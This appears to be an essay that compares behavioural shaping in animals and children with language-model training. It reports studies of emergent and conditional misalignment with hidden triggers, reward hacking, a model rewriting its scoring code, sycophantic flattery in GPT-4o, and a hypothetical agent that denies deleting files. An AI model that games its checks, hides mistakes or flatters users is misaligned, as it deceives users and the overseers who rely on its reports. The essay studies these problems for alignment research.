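Rewarding success can narrow a model's behaviour, much as constant food narrowed the pigeons' pecking. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reviews several studies in which rewarding correct final answers made a model more accurate but its outputs less diverse. Researchers often measure this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that always tries the same method may solve many problems on its first attempt but few more in another hundred attempts.

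*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested the opposite approach, penalising wrong answers and doing nothing about correct ones. The title uses "negative reinforcement" loosely, since in operant psychology it means strengthening a behaviour by removing something unpleasant. Training on penalties alone improved performance over a wide range of *k*, the number of attempts allowed per problem, and often matched or beat standard methods that use both rewards and penalties. The model's answers also stayed more varied, because the probability taken from wrong answers went to other answers the model was already fairly likely to give.

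The same algebra explains this result and the squeezing effect, though the two seem to conflict. A penalty shifts probability towards outputs the model already favours. If the model is penalised for its own common wrong answers, more probability is left for the alternatives, including correct ones. If the penalised answer came from elsewhere and the model rarely gives it, the penalty mostly strengthens the model's favourite answer, whether or not that answer is good. Penalties alone also work only if the model already gives some correct answers a reasonable probability, since otherwise it would only exchange one wrong answer for another.

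Most training combines penalties with rewards. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what the penalties contribute to this combination. They collected the final model's answers to prompts it hadn't trained on. Then, for saved versions of the model from earlier in training, they calculated separately whether the penalty and reward parts of the next update would make those answers more or less likely.

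| Training method | Effect of the rewards | Effect of the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties alone, to make a model forget information | None used | Towards the final answers |
| DPO, new prompts from the training set's own distribution | Towards the final answers | No clear push towards them |
| DPO, related prompts from a different set | Towards them early, away later | Away from them early, towards them later |
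| PPO and GRPO, on fresh rollouts | Towards the final answers | Away from them |

PPO, an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO, estimates an advantage for each token. With both methods, the penalties roughly offset the pull of the rewards towards the final answers. Wang and colleagues think this helps keep the model exploring. The evidence fits that view, but it doesn't show that a model pushed away from its final answers finds better ones along the way.

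In DPO, Wang and colleagues also tried removing the part that pushed against the final answers at each stage, which was the penalties early on and the rewards later. Leaving out either one made the model's responses beat those of a comparison model less often. The opposing push therefore helped, probably by keeping the other part from going too far.

They then varied the strength of the penalties during training. One version of GRPO increased them as more groups contained only successes, which is when a model is most likely to settle on a single method. The adjusted methods beat the standard ones on conversation, reasoning and tool use. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement* also recommends giving penalties more weight than usual, but keeps some reward for correct answers.

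Across these studies, penalties can steer a model towards particular answers when it trains on penalties alone, and can help preserve variety when it trains on its own outputs. Wang and colleagues object to treating the effect of one penalty as a guide to a whole training run, because the squeezing calculation describes a single step, and rewards and later penalties may push the other way. Deng and colleagues' tests also mostly measured single updates. This partly explains why correct answers could lose probability in those tests even though full training with penalties gave better results than training without them.

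### Which half carries over

A language model can reproduce the part of extinction that makes shaping possible. When a common output scores below the model's average and alternatives score above it, training makes the common output less likely and the alternatives more likely. A pigeon also becomes more variable when nothing it does is rewarded, and it may respond harder for a while, but neither effect follows from the algebra for a model.

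The source of a penalised output matters because it largely determines how common that output is. A model's own failures appear in training about as often as the model produces them, so most penalties fall on mistakes it commonly makes. Training penalises a stored failure however rarely the model would produce it. By the time DPO reaches a stored pair, the current model may already have stopped giving the rejected response. Penalising that response again does little to improve the model's behaviour and risks narrowing the range of its other responses.

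Even a penalty on a common output doesn't steer the model towards a better one. Suppose an agent that deletes files by mistake admits it when asked 90 per cent of the time, denies it 9 per cent of the time and reports it unprompted 1 per cent of the time. Its developers decide that admitting a mistake only when asked is no longer good enough, so they give that response a fixed penalty and leave the others unscored. One step of the kind in the softmax table cuts these admissions from 90 to 88.2 per cent. Almost all of the lost probability goes to denials, which rise from 9 to 10.7 per cent, while unprompted reports rise only from 1 to 1.1 per cent. To make the agent more candid, the developers would also have to reward unprompted reports and keep denial the worst-scoring option.

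## Do habits trained early last, and can later training remove them?

Some habits outlast the rule that produced them, and others return after training seems to have removed them. The evidence on early habits includes a laboratory study of students and several experiments that add safety material to pretraining at different times. The evidence on removal comes from clinics that treat destructive behaviour and from attempts to repair language models after bad training.

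### Practice that demands variety

In *Effects of Practice on Variability, Effects of Variability on Transfer*, Stokes, Lai and colleagues ran five experiments with a computer game to test whether people who have to vary what they do go on varying it. Students moved a diamond from the top of a pyramid to the bottom by pressing the left or right arrow key seven times, once for each row. This gave them 128 possible paths, leading to eight exits. A path earned a point if it ended at a permitted exit. Some students also had to follow a lag rule, which required each path to differ from their last one, two or five paths.

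The first experiment compared 30 students in three groups. One group had to reach the right exits by any path, another also had to follow the lag rule, and the third had to follow it half the time. After 300 points, the experimenters dropped the lag rule and gave everyone the same wide choice of exits. Students who had practised under the rule kept taking more varied paths, although repeating one path would have earned as many points. A second experiment, with 45 students, extended this final phase from 100 points to 250, and the difference lasted.

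The demand for variety made students less accurate during practice. It helped them when the task changed:

| Experiment | New task | Result for students who had practised with the lag rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (30 students) | One exit on a smaller pyramid, then the same exit with a lag rule | More accurate, but not significantly more varied |
| 4 (20 students) | The same kind of task on a smaller pyramid and then on the original one, after a half-hour break | More accurate and more varied |
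| 5 (20 students) | Switching between two exits after every point | More accurate and more varied |

The fifth experiment is the most informative, because the new tasks in the third and fourth included a lag rule that only some students had practised. Stokes and colleagues conclude that practising variety makes people quicker to notice when the rules have changed, but a student who varies more will also find the other exit sooner by chance, without noticing any change. The new task lasted only six points, and no student could explain afterwards how they had earned them.

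These experiments don't show that *early* practice matters most, because the lag rule applied throughout training. Variety in an early block correlated with variety at the end, but the correlation pools groups that differed at both times. An earlier study by Stokes and Balsam (2001) is better evidence. They required very high variety from students at different points in training. Students who had to meet this requirement at the very start mostly failed, so their variety was rarely rewarded and did not last. Students who had to meet it late varied more for a while, then returned to their old level. The requirement had a lasting effect only when it came shortly after students had learned the basics.

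The students kept varying their paths after the lag rule ended, though they were free to settle on one. A model could also keep varying its paths, but only because equal scores for every permitted path would leave its weights unchanged.

### When should safety training begin?

The rodent trainer's first proposal was to give models feedback on their conduct early. Three recent studies are relevant because they vary when safety-related text enters pretraining, but their findings seem to conflict.

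In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The safety material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and harmful text with a special warning marker scattered through it. One model got this material from the start, another after 20 per cent of pretraining and a third after 60 per cent. The second and third saw only safe text until then, and a fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

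With ordinary sampling, starting after 20 or 60 per cent gave the safest models, straight after pretraining and after standard instruction training. The model that had seen only safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining. After further training on school mathematics, the 20 per cent start held up best.

The results changed with SafeBeam, a search method that follows ten possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning marker. SafeBeam generally worked best when the model had seen the marker from the first token. But models that first saw it after 20 or 60 per cent of training better resisted strings of text that a computer had optimised to defeat their refusals.

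Models that started earlier also saw more safety material. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. This shows that more material is not always better, but a moderate amount might still work best regardless of when the model gets it.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations to the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights. The test was a set of two-choice dilemmas. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Adding the documents throughout pretraining, as about 1 per cent of the text, cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent on dilemmas that the documents resembled, and from 40 to 6 per cent on others.

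Tice and colleagues then added the documents only in roughly the last tenth of training, or only in the last hundredth. Before post-training, adding the documents late changed the models' choices most. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout made misaligned choices 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for the model trained on them only at the very end. The late model needed only about a tenth as many documents. Each condition had only one training run, so the two-point difference could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of early and late training, because the model that saw the documents throughout also saw them at the end.

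A model that saw documents about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned after post-training than a model that saw none. But when the documents came late, they could cause an increase in misaligned choices that persisted through post-training.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, argue for starting at the first token of pretraining. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging the content against a constitution, a written set of values. They trained one model with 3 billion weights on the comments throughout pretraining, and another of the same size on them only in the final stage of pretraining. Both were trained to predict exactly the same tokens, which makes this the cleanest comparison of timing in the three studies.

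The model that started early more often chose the answer that fitted the constitution, and it made fewer misaligned choices in dilemmas unlike anything in its training. Late comments had little effect on the constitution test and did not improve choices in the dilemmas, but they worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Study | Added text | Test | Best time to start |
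|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | Rewritten harmful pages, refusals and warning markers | Harmful requests, ordinary sampling | After 20 to 60 per cent |
| Sam and colleagues | The same | Harmful requests, SafeBeam | Usually the first token |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about well-behaved AIs | Dilemmas, before post-training | Near the end |
| Tice and colleagues | The same | Dilemmas, after post-training | The first token, by a small margin |
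| Minder and colleagues | First-person comments on documents | Dilemmas and constitution | The first token |
| Minder and colleagues | The same | Jailbreaks | The final stage |

The studies disagree partly because they used different tests. For refusing harmful requests under ordinary sampling, neither Sam and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues found that training has to start at the first token. The results conflict on dilemmas, where text added late in training worked well for Tice and colleagues but not for Minder and colleagues.

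Model size is a poor explanation for the difference between the two studies' results. In the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points to 19 when Minder and colleagues moved from a model with 1.7 billion weights to one with 3 billion and trained it on five times as much text. If that trend continued, the larger models that Tice and colleagues used should have gained even more from an early start.

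Post-training is a better candidate explanation. Minder and colleagues found that early comments improved choices in the dilemmas only if post-training used answers in the same voice as the comments. The post-training safety data in *Alignment Pretraining* was mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language, whereas its dilemmas were about deception and the pursuit of power. That mismatch may have hidden an advantage of starting early. The type of text may matter too, since a model could perhaps learn at any time what well-behaved AIs do, while a consistent voice might take longer to establish. Separating these explanations would take a single experiment that varied the text, its timing and the post-training.

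All three studies vary what the model reads during pretraining, but none scores the model's own outputs at that stage, so they don't test the rodent trainer's proposal directly. A model that can barely write a sentence also has no behavior to score. Stokes and Balsam's students had a similar problem when they had to vary their play before they knew how to play the game.

### How well the early lessons held

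Minder and colleagues also tested whether what a model learned early would survive later training. For each of five articles of the constitution, they removed every post-training example that cited it. The model trained on the comments from the start still cited the missing article, on average, 21 per cent as often as it did after the full post-training. A model never trained on the comments did not cite the missing articles.

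The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of the models did worse on the constitution test and in the dilemmas, but those that had started early stayed ahead. Refusals weakened much more. A set of direct harmful requests had succeeded about 2 per cent of the time, and now succeeded between 20 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An early start gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the old safety examples into the chemistry training kept the rate at about 2 per cent. Dog trainers do something similar when they occasionally reward a dog for following a rule it already knows.

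### When an old habit returns

Resurgence is the return of an extinguished behaviour when the behaviour that replaced it stops being rewarded. Suppose a child hits people to get a tablet computer. A therapist teaches the child to hand over a card instead, and makes sure hitting no longer works. But no parent can produce the tablet every time, so the therapist gradually adds periods when the card doesn't work either. During those periods the child may start hitting again.

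*Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* covers 25 courses of this kind of treatment for 20 people aged 2 to 19. Destructive behaviour returned at least once in 19 of the 25 courses, and at 47 of the 111 steps that made reward scarcer. At those 47 steps, its highest rate rose from an average of 13 per cent of the pre-treatment level to 66 per cent. At eight steps it reached or exceeded the average pre-treatment level. It subsided every time, but the therapists were highly trained, and a parent who gives in and hands over the tablet would reward the hitting again.

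The counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because chance could produce many of them. A step counted as resurgence if the worst of the first three sessions after it was worse than the worst of the last five sessions before it. If the step had no effect and no two sessions tied, the worst of the eight sessions would fall among the last three 38 per cent of the time, close to the 42 per cent that the therapists saw. Many sessions probably tied at zero, which would lower the chance figure. The size of the increases is stronger evidence, although averaging only the steps with an increase exaggerates that size.

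*Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of reducing resurgence. According to behavioural momentum theory, old habits are harder to disrupt in settings where the learner has received more reward. The theory predicts less resurgence if destructive behaviour earned less reward before treatment, if the replacement earns less reward during treatment, or if treatment lasts longer.

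Each child went through treatment in two settings, marked by different coloured lights and posters, and only one setting included the change under test. Then the therapists rewarded neither the destructive behaviour nor its replacement. Mitteer and colleagues collected 24 data sets and excluded three in which destructive behaviour hardly returned.

| Change in the test setting | Less resurgence as a share of the earlier rate | Less resurgence in acts per minute |
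|---|---|---|
| Less frequent reward for destructive behaviour before treatment | 6 of 6 children | 3 of 6 |
| Less frequent reward for the replacement | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Three times as much treatment | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All three changes | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The columns differ because some children had behaved destructively more often in the test setting before treatment, and dividing by that higher rate makes the resurgence look smaller. One boy's resurgence was lower in the test setting as a share of his earlier rate. But he performed 11 destructive acts per minute there and 9.8 in the other setting, and the number of acts matters more for the people he might hurt.

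Practising the replacement behaviour for longer did not reliably protect the children, and Mitteer and colleagues advise against prolonging treatment for that purpose. Rewarding destructive behaviour less often before treatment looks more promising, but only on the more favourable measure. It is also awkward in practice, because the children behaved destructively about six times a minute on average when rewarded this way.

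Ending the reward for a replacement behaviour would not alone make a model's old habit return. Penalising the replacement might bring the habit back if it is now the most likely alternative, as denial was in the case of the deleted file. This would look like resurgence, but it requires only that the old habit kept some probability.

### Misconduct behind a cue

A model can also return to an old habit without any further training. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code without warning the user can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, such as by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether common remedies remove it.

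In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20 per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model then gave harmless answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent were. GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less cleanly and gave some misaligned answers to general questions too.

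Next they trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models on eight general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the code training. They also trained models first on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations.

| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
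|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20 per cent insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90 per cent insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20 per cent insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90 per cent insecure code | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

Diluting the insecure code with other data made the models look safe on the standard test but left much of the misconduct in place. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, the other 10% was enough to make GPT-4o behave well under ordinary prompts. The data paired code with bad conduct and conversation with good conduct, and the models learned to behave differently in the two contexts. An animal trainer might recognise this as discrimination training, like feeding a pigeon for pecking under a green light but never under a red one.

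Training on helpful conversations afterwards worked far better. With the coding prompt, 0.41 per cent of answers were then misaligned, which is about ten out of 2,400 (three training runs, with 100 answers to each of eight questions), compared with one or two under the ordinary prompt. Dubiński and colleagues stress that this is still about a tenfold difference, but the later training removed nearly all the misconduct that this test could detect.

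Training on 10,000 helpful conversations may not have weakened the cue's effect, though. For GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues cite misalignment rates of 20 per cent on ordinary prompts and 65 per cent on prompts that evoke coding, which means the cue multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about seven. After the helpful conversations, it still multiplied them by somewhere between four and ten. This fits their hypothesis that bad training creates a general tendency and a separate one tied to context, and that later training mainly reduces the general one. The comparison is rough because it combines figures from different tests and because the model gave so few misaligned answers after the later training.

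A remedy called *inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour appropriate, so that the model ties the behaviour to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on training data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked their name in the format used for those answers. When the training prompts included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the models in nine out of ten runs almost never called themselves Hitler unless the instruction was present again, in which case they did so nearly every time.

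Other instructions could also trigger the persona, including the opposite one, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied greatly between runs, and with a different inoculation instruction, only very similar wording brought the persona back. A developer who doesn't know which examples caused the problem would be unlikely to guess such triggers.

### Does it help if the model writes the examples?

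Dubiński and colleagues also compared training on a model's own answers with training on another model's. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions incorrectly, then trained each model on both sets of answers, keeping the same instruction in the prompt. They discarded any answer containing a word that began with "a". Without such a filter, a model would have had almost nothing to learn from its own answers.

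When the original instruction was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the general questions 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own lies, and 21.6 per cent after training on Qwen's. With similar or opposite instructions, the version trained on its own lies gave no misaligned answers. When the experiment used a longer instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 also did much better after training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not. Across a range of training sets, DeepSeek and Qwen misbehaved more after training on text to which they had assigned lower probability. This resembles the earlier finding that models forget less when training stays close to what they already do.

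The models wrote these answers once, before training, and no update penalised anything, so the procedure is closer to supervised training on stored answers than to reinforcement learning.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning. The models learned to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

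Of these results, this one is the closest to shaping gone wrong, because the models' own attempts earned the reward that established the habit. Even though the attempts were fresh, the misconduct spread, and later training did not remove it everywhere. Inoculation prompting worked better here than in the small experiments, reducing the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the models without the inoculation instruction, so that figure does not show what misalignment would return if the instruction were present.

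### Are these the same kind of relapse?

Conditional misalignment resembles *renewal*, animal researchers' term for a relapse that follows a return to an earlier setting, more than it resembles resurgence. Resurgence can happen in an unchanged setting when the replacement behaviour loses its reward. In conditional misalignment, the model's weights are fixed and no reward changes at the moment of relapse, but a different prompt brings out a different part of what the model has already learned.

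Findings from models, children and pigeons suggest that learning to stop a behavior in one setting does not fully carry over to another. For a model, the training rule explains how this can happen. Training on helpful conversations changes the weights to make good answers more likely in conversation, and it improves answers to coding prompts only as far as they depend on the same weights in the same way. Nobody can inspect the corresponding update in a child or a pigeon, so we can only guess that the mechanism is the same.

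The goblins had the opposite problem. They spread well beyond the personality that had earned the reward. Rewarding a habit in one context can therefore spread it widely, and corrective training in another context can leave part of a habit behind.

A proper test for resurgence in a model would use the same prompts throughout. Researchers would reward one habit, train a replacement until the old habit was rare, and then penalise the replacement. A second model would skip the first stage but be adjusted so that the old habit was equally rare when the penalties began. If the habit returned faster in the first model, the early reward would have had a lasting effect beyond how likely the habit still was when the penalties began.

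Context is a more immediate concern for developers. If they train the agent that deleted a file to admit its mistakes, but only in ordinary conversation, it might pass every honesty test in chat and still hide a deletion while working with software tools. They would need to include jobs with tools in both the training and the tests, especially the kinds of job in which hiding a mistake used to earn a good score.

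## Who should judge the attempts, and must the judge change as the learner does?

Skinner could raise the standard moment to moment because he was watching the bird. Developers often fit a reward model once and use it for a whole training run, even though the model it scores changes with every update. Whether this is a problem depends on what a judge needs to know about the learner. Experiments on human teachers can help answer that, because people adjust their feedback to the learner without being told to.

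### The same step, praised or scolded

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog bad, alright or good at this. A bad dog cut straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

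The researchers had fixed the dog's moves in advance. In the first two runs it behaved as described, and in the third every dog took the long route. The first step of that third run earned this feedback:

| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched the dog perform badly tended to praise the step, while the others tended to scold the dog for it. MacGlashan and colleagues think judging a step against the learner's earlier behavior is good teaching, because a trainer can praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement, discourage it later, and gradually stop praising what the learner already does reliably.

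### Why COACH treats feedback as an advantage

Their algorithm, COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans), treats a trainer's feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected value of the outcome if the learner takes action *a* in situation *s* and then acts as usual. *V*(*s*) is the expected value if it acts as usual from the start. The action's advantage is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). Suppose three actions lead to outcomes worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle action has an advantage of about 0.5 for a learner that nearly always picks the worst action, and about −0.5 for one that nearly always picks the best. Once the learner always picks the best action, that action's advantage is zero, so praise for it should fade as the learner improves.

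COACH uses the trainer's number in place of *A* in the policy-gradient rule. It doesn't need a program to subtract the average score, as GRPO does, because the trainer has in effect already done so by judging the step against what the learner usually does.

An algorithm that treats a trainer's feedback as a fixed reward can unlearn good behavior when the trainer praises it less. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a small wheeled robot with TAMER, an older method that predicts the reward for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove off. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so the prediction for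 staying still fell below the one for driving. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

COACH learned five behaviours on this robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three and kept forgetting parts of them. But one of COACH's inventors did all the training, so this is more a demonstration than a fair comparison.

The dog experiment also fits the theory only partly. When a dog that always takes the long route does so again, its advantage is zero, but people gave it −18.3. They may have expected their training to have had some effect by then. They also knew the shortest route, and seem to have judged the dog against that as well as against its past behavior.

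### Praise as a message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked what teachers expect a learner to do with praise. A learner might treat it as something to collect, or as a sign that the last action was right. These two readings lead to different behavior when the learner can go round in a loop and earn the same praise again.

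The dog's task was to follow a four-step path to a house and keep out of the garden beside it. In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by 24 different dogs, on a scale from −1 to 1. By their own account of what a dog would like, 36 of them gave feedback that made some loop worth repeating. In one loop, which earned the dog 1.20 on average, it walked three steps along the path and then cut back through the garden to the start, without ever reaching the house.

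Many participants rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones. About as many rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could earn treats by pacing back and forth. People cut their rewards as a dog improved, but after two perfect days the loop through the garden still earned 0.67. In a separate experiment, after seven perfect days, it earned 0.19, which could be due to chance.

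Next, 180 people each trained a learning program for ten simulated days. Some programs maximised total reward, and others treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind consistently learned to enter the house. The reward-maximisers went back for more praise, and their teachers did not reduce their praise for the intermediate steps. Simulated teachers who gave large rewards for entering the house and punished garden visits and backward steps succeeded with every program, so the task was learnable and the failures came from how people usually taught it.

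Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH can settle on the wrong behaviour because it does not account for how much later rewards should be discounted. They proved that a corrected version converges whether the trainer's numbers are rewards, advantages or marks of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For the marks, however, the proof assumes that the learner can earn 1 at every step forever. That assumption fails in a task that ends at the house. With a discount factor of 0.9, four right steps earn 3.44 in total, while endlessly stepping forward and back earns 5.26.

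An agent that gets a bonus for every promising step may be able to collect it repeatedly by going in a loop, as the simulated cyclist did when it circled near its starting point. A language model that gets one score for one answer has no such loop to exploit. Ho and colleagues' results suggest that a person asked to praise an agent's good steps will tend to create these loops without noticing.

### Five kinds of judge

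The judges available to a developer differ in what they can assess and in what they pay too much for.

| Judge | What it can assess | What it tends to over-reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Fine points of quality, in a small number of outputs | Steps in the right direction, and faults there was no time to find |
| Users | Whether they liked an answer, across millions of conversations | Agreement and flattery |
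| Learned reward model | Large numbers of outputs like those it was fitted to | Length, and some unfamiliar outputs |
| Stronger model | Large numbers of outputs, with written reasons, at a higher price | A narrow style that happens to score well |
| Automatic checker | Whether a result passes a test | Anything that passes, including tampering |

The entry for experts is partly an inference from Ho and colleagues' volunteers, who were not experts. The faults of learned reward models are better documented. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that these models tend to prefer long answers even when the length makes them less informative or coherent. They can also score outputs too highly when their training data did not cover them.

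An automatic checker can score attempts without fatigue, but a model may benefit from exploiting the checker's flaws only late in training. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a programming task in which the model could rewrite the code that scored it. The model tried this from the start and failed, so it went back to solving the problems. It returned to tampering once that brought more reward than further improvement at the task. A developer who tested the checker only early in the run might have concluded that it was secure.

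These judges usually reduce their assessment to a number, which discards much of the detail. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to keep that detail in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. They train a model to write answers that fit a given comment, then ask it for answers that fit a favourable one and collect new comments on the results. In their pilot experiments, this matched or beat GRPO.

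### When users liked the flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

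A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher overall if ratings carry less than a third of the weight. At 35 per cent, the flattering answer scores 0.64 and the candid one 0.63. If training divides by the spread of the scores, as GRPO usually does, that small lead moves the model as much as a large one would.

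OpenAI's automatic tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

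The trial with users was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of judge as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery during training, they will probably do so in a trial as well. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy being told that a bad plan is brilliant and rate the reply at once, but regret it a month later.

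It is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with the same update trained without the new reward. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

### Learning from an expert's comments

An expert might have caught the flattery, but no expert can score every output in a training run. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether a small model could stand in for the expert if it kept learning from the expert's comments. The learner, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to write a 1,000-word plan for the first experiment in a proposed alignment research project. A second copy of Haiku was the routine judge, or proxy, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 played the human expert.

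Opus first graded several thousand of Haiku's plans and explained each grade. The researchers fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce these gradings in full, then used it to score the learner's plans for 250 updates. The learner then wrote new plans, Opus graded them, and the researchers fine-tuned the proxy on the new gradings before resuming training.

For comparison, a learner trained directly on Opus's scores raised its score by 18 points, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. This gain counts as the full gap to recover. A repeat of the study used short stories by Qwen3-8B, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert.

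| How the proxy learned from the expert | Share of the gap recovered | Expert gradings used, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku: no updates | 39% | Only enough to tell when to stop |
| Haiku: new grading instructions | About 35% | About 1/30 |
| Haiku: fine-tuning on full gradings | 100% | About 1/10 |
| Qwen: no updates | 8% | Only enough to tell when to stop |
| Qwen: new grading instructions | Up to 35% | About 1/50 |
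| Qwen: fine-tuning on full gradings | About 80% | As few as 1/20 |
| Qwen: fine-tuning on more gradings | 100% | About 1/3 |

When the proxy was not updated, the learner's real quality rose for a while and then fell within a few hundred learner updates, while the proxy's scores kept improving. The damage was hard to undo, so the researchers who used new instructions checked with the expert regularly and stopped before it went far. Rewriting the instructions helped little after the first round, and for Haiku it never worked better than leaving them unchanged.

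The expert's written comments mattered more than the scores. When the researchers fitted a proxy for the story-writer to the scores alone, the learner began to exploit it within 200 updates, and did so again after every refresh. Proxies trained with only the comments did as well as those trained with both.

Full recovery means only that Opus scored the learner as highly as it would have after direct training. Opus provided both the training feedback and the final scores, so neither could reveal a fault that it consistently missed. Training on its scores for too long also made the outputs increasingly similar, and the researchers had to choose a stopping point by hand. They ran each method only once or twice.

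### When the learner outgrows the judge

A judge can be wrong without doing harm. If it gives every attempt in a group half a point too much, subtracting the average removes the error. Ye and Benton derive a rough rule for the harmful kind. For a small update, the change in true quality is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{true}}\,A_{\text{judge}}\big]$$

where the two advantages come from the true scores and the judge's. Take four attempts with true scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the judge scores the first three correctly but gives the last 0.9, the average product is slightly negative, and training makes the learner worse. One overrated attempt in four is enough.

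Training also makes the learner produce more of whatever the judge overrates. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, measured this with a learner that proposes changes to how other language models are trained. Testing a proposal properly means training a model, so they had GPT-6-sol predict the benefit, with the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. At three points in the main run, they ran real experiments on proposals the judge rated most highly at the time and added the results to the prompt. A comparison run used only the original 100 results throughout.

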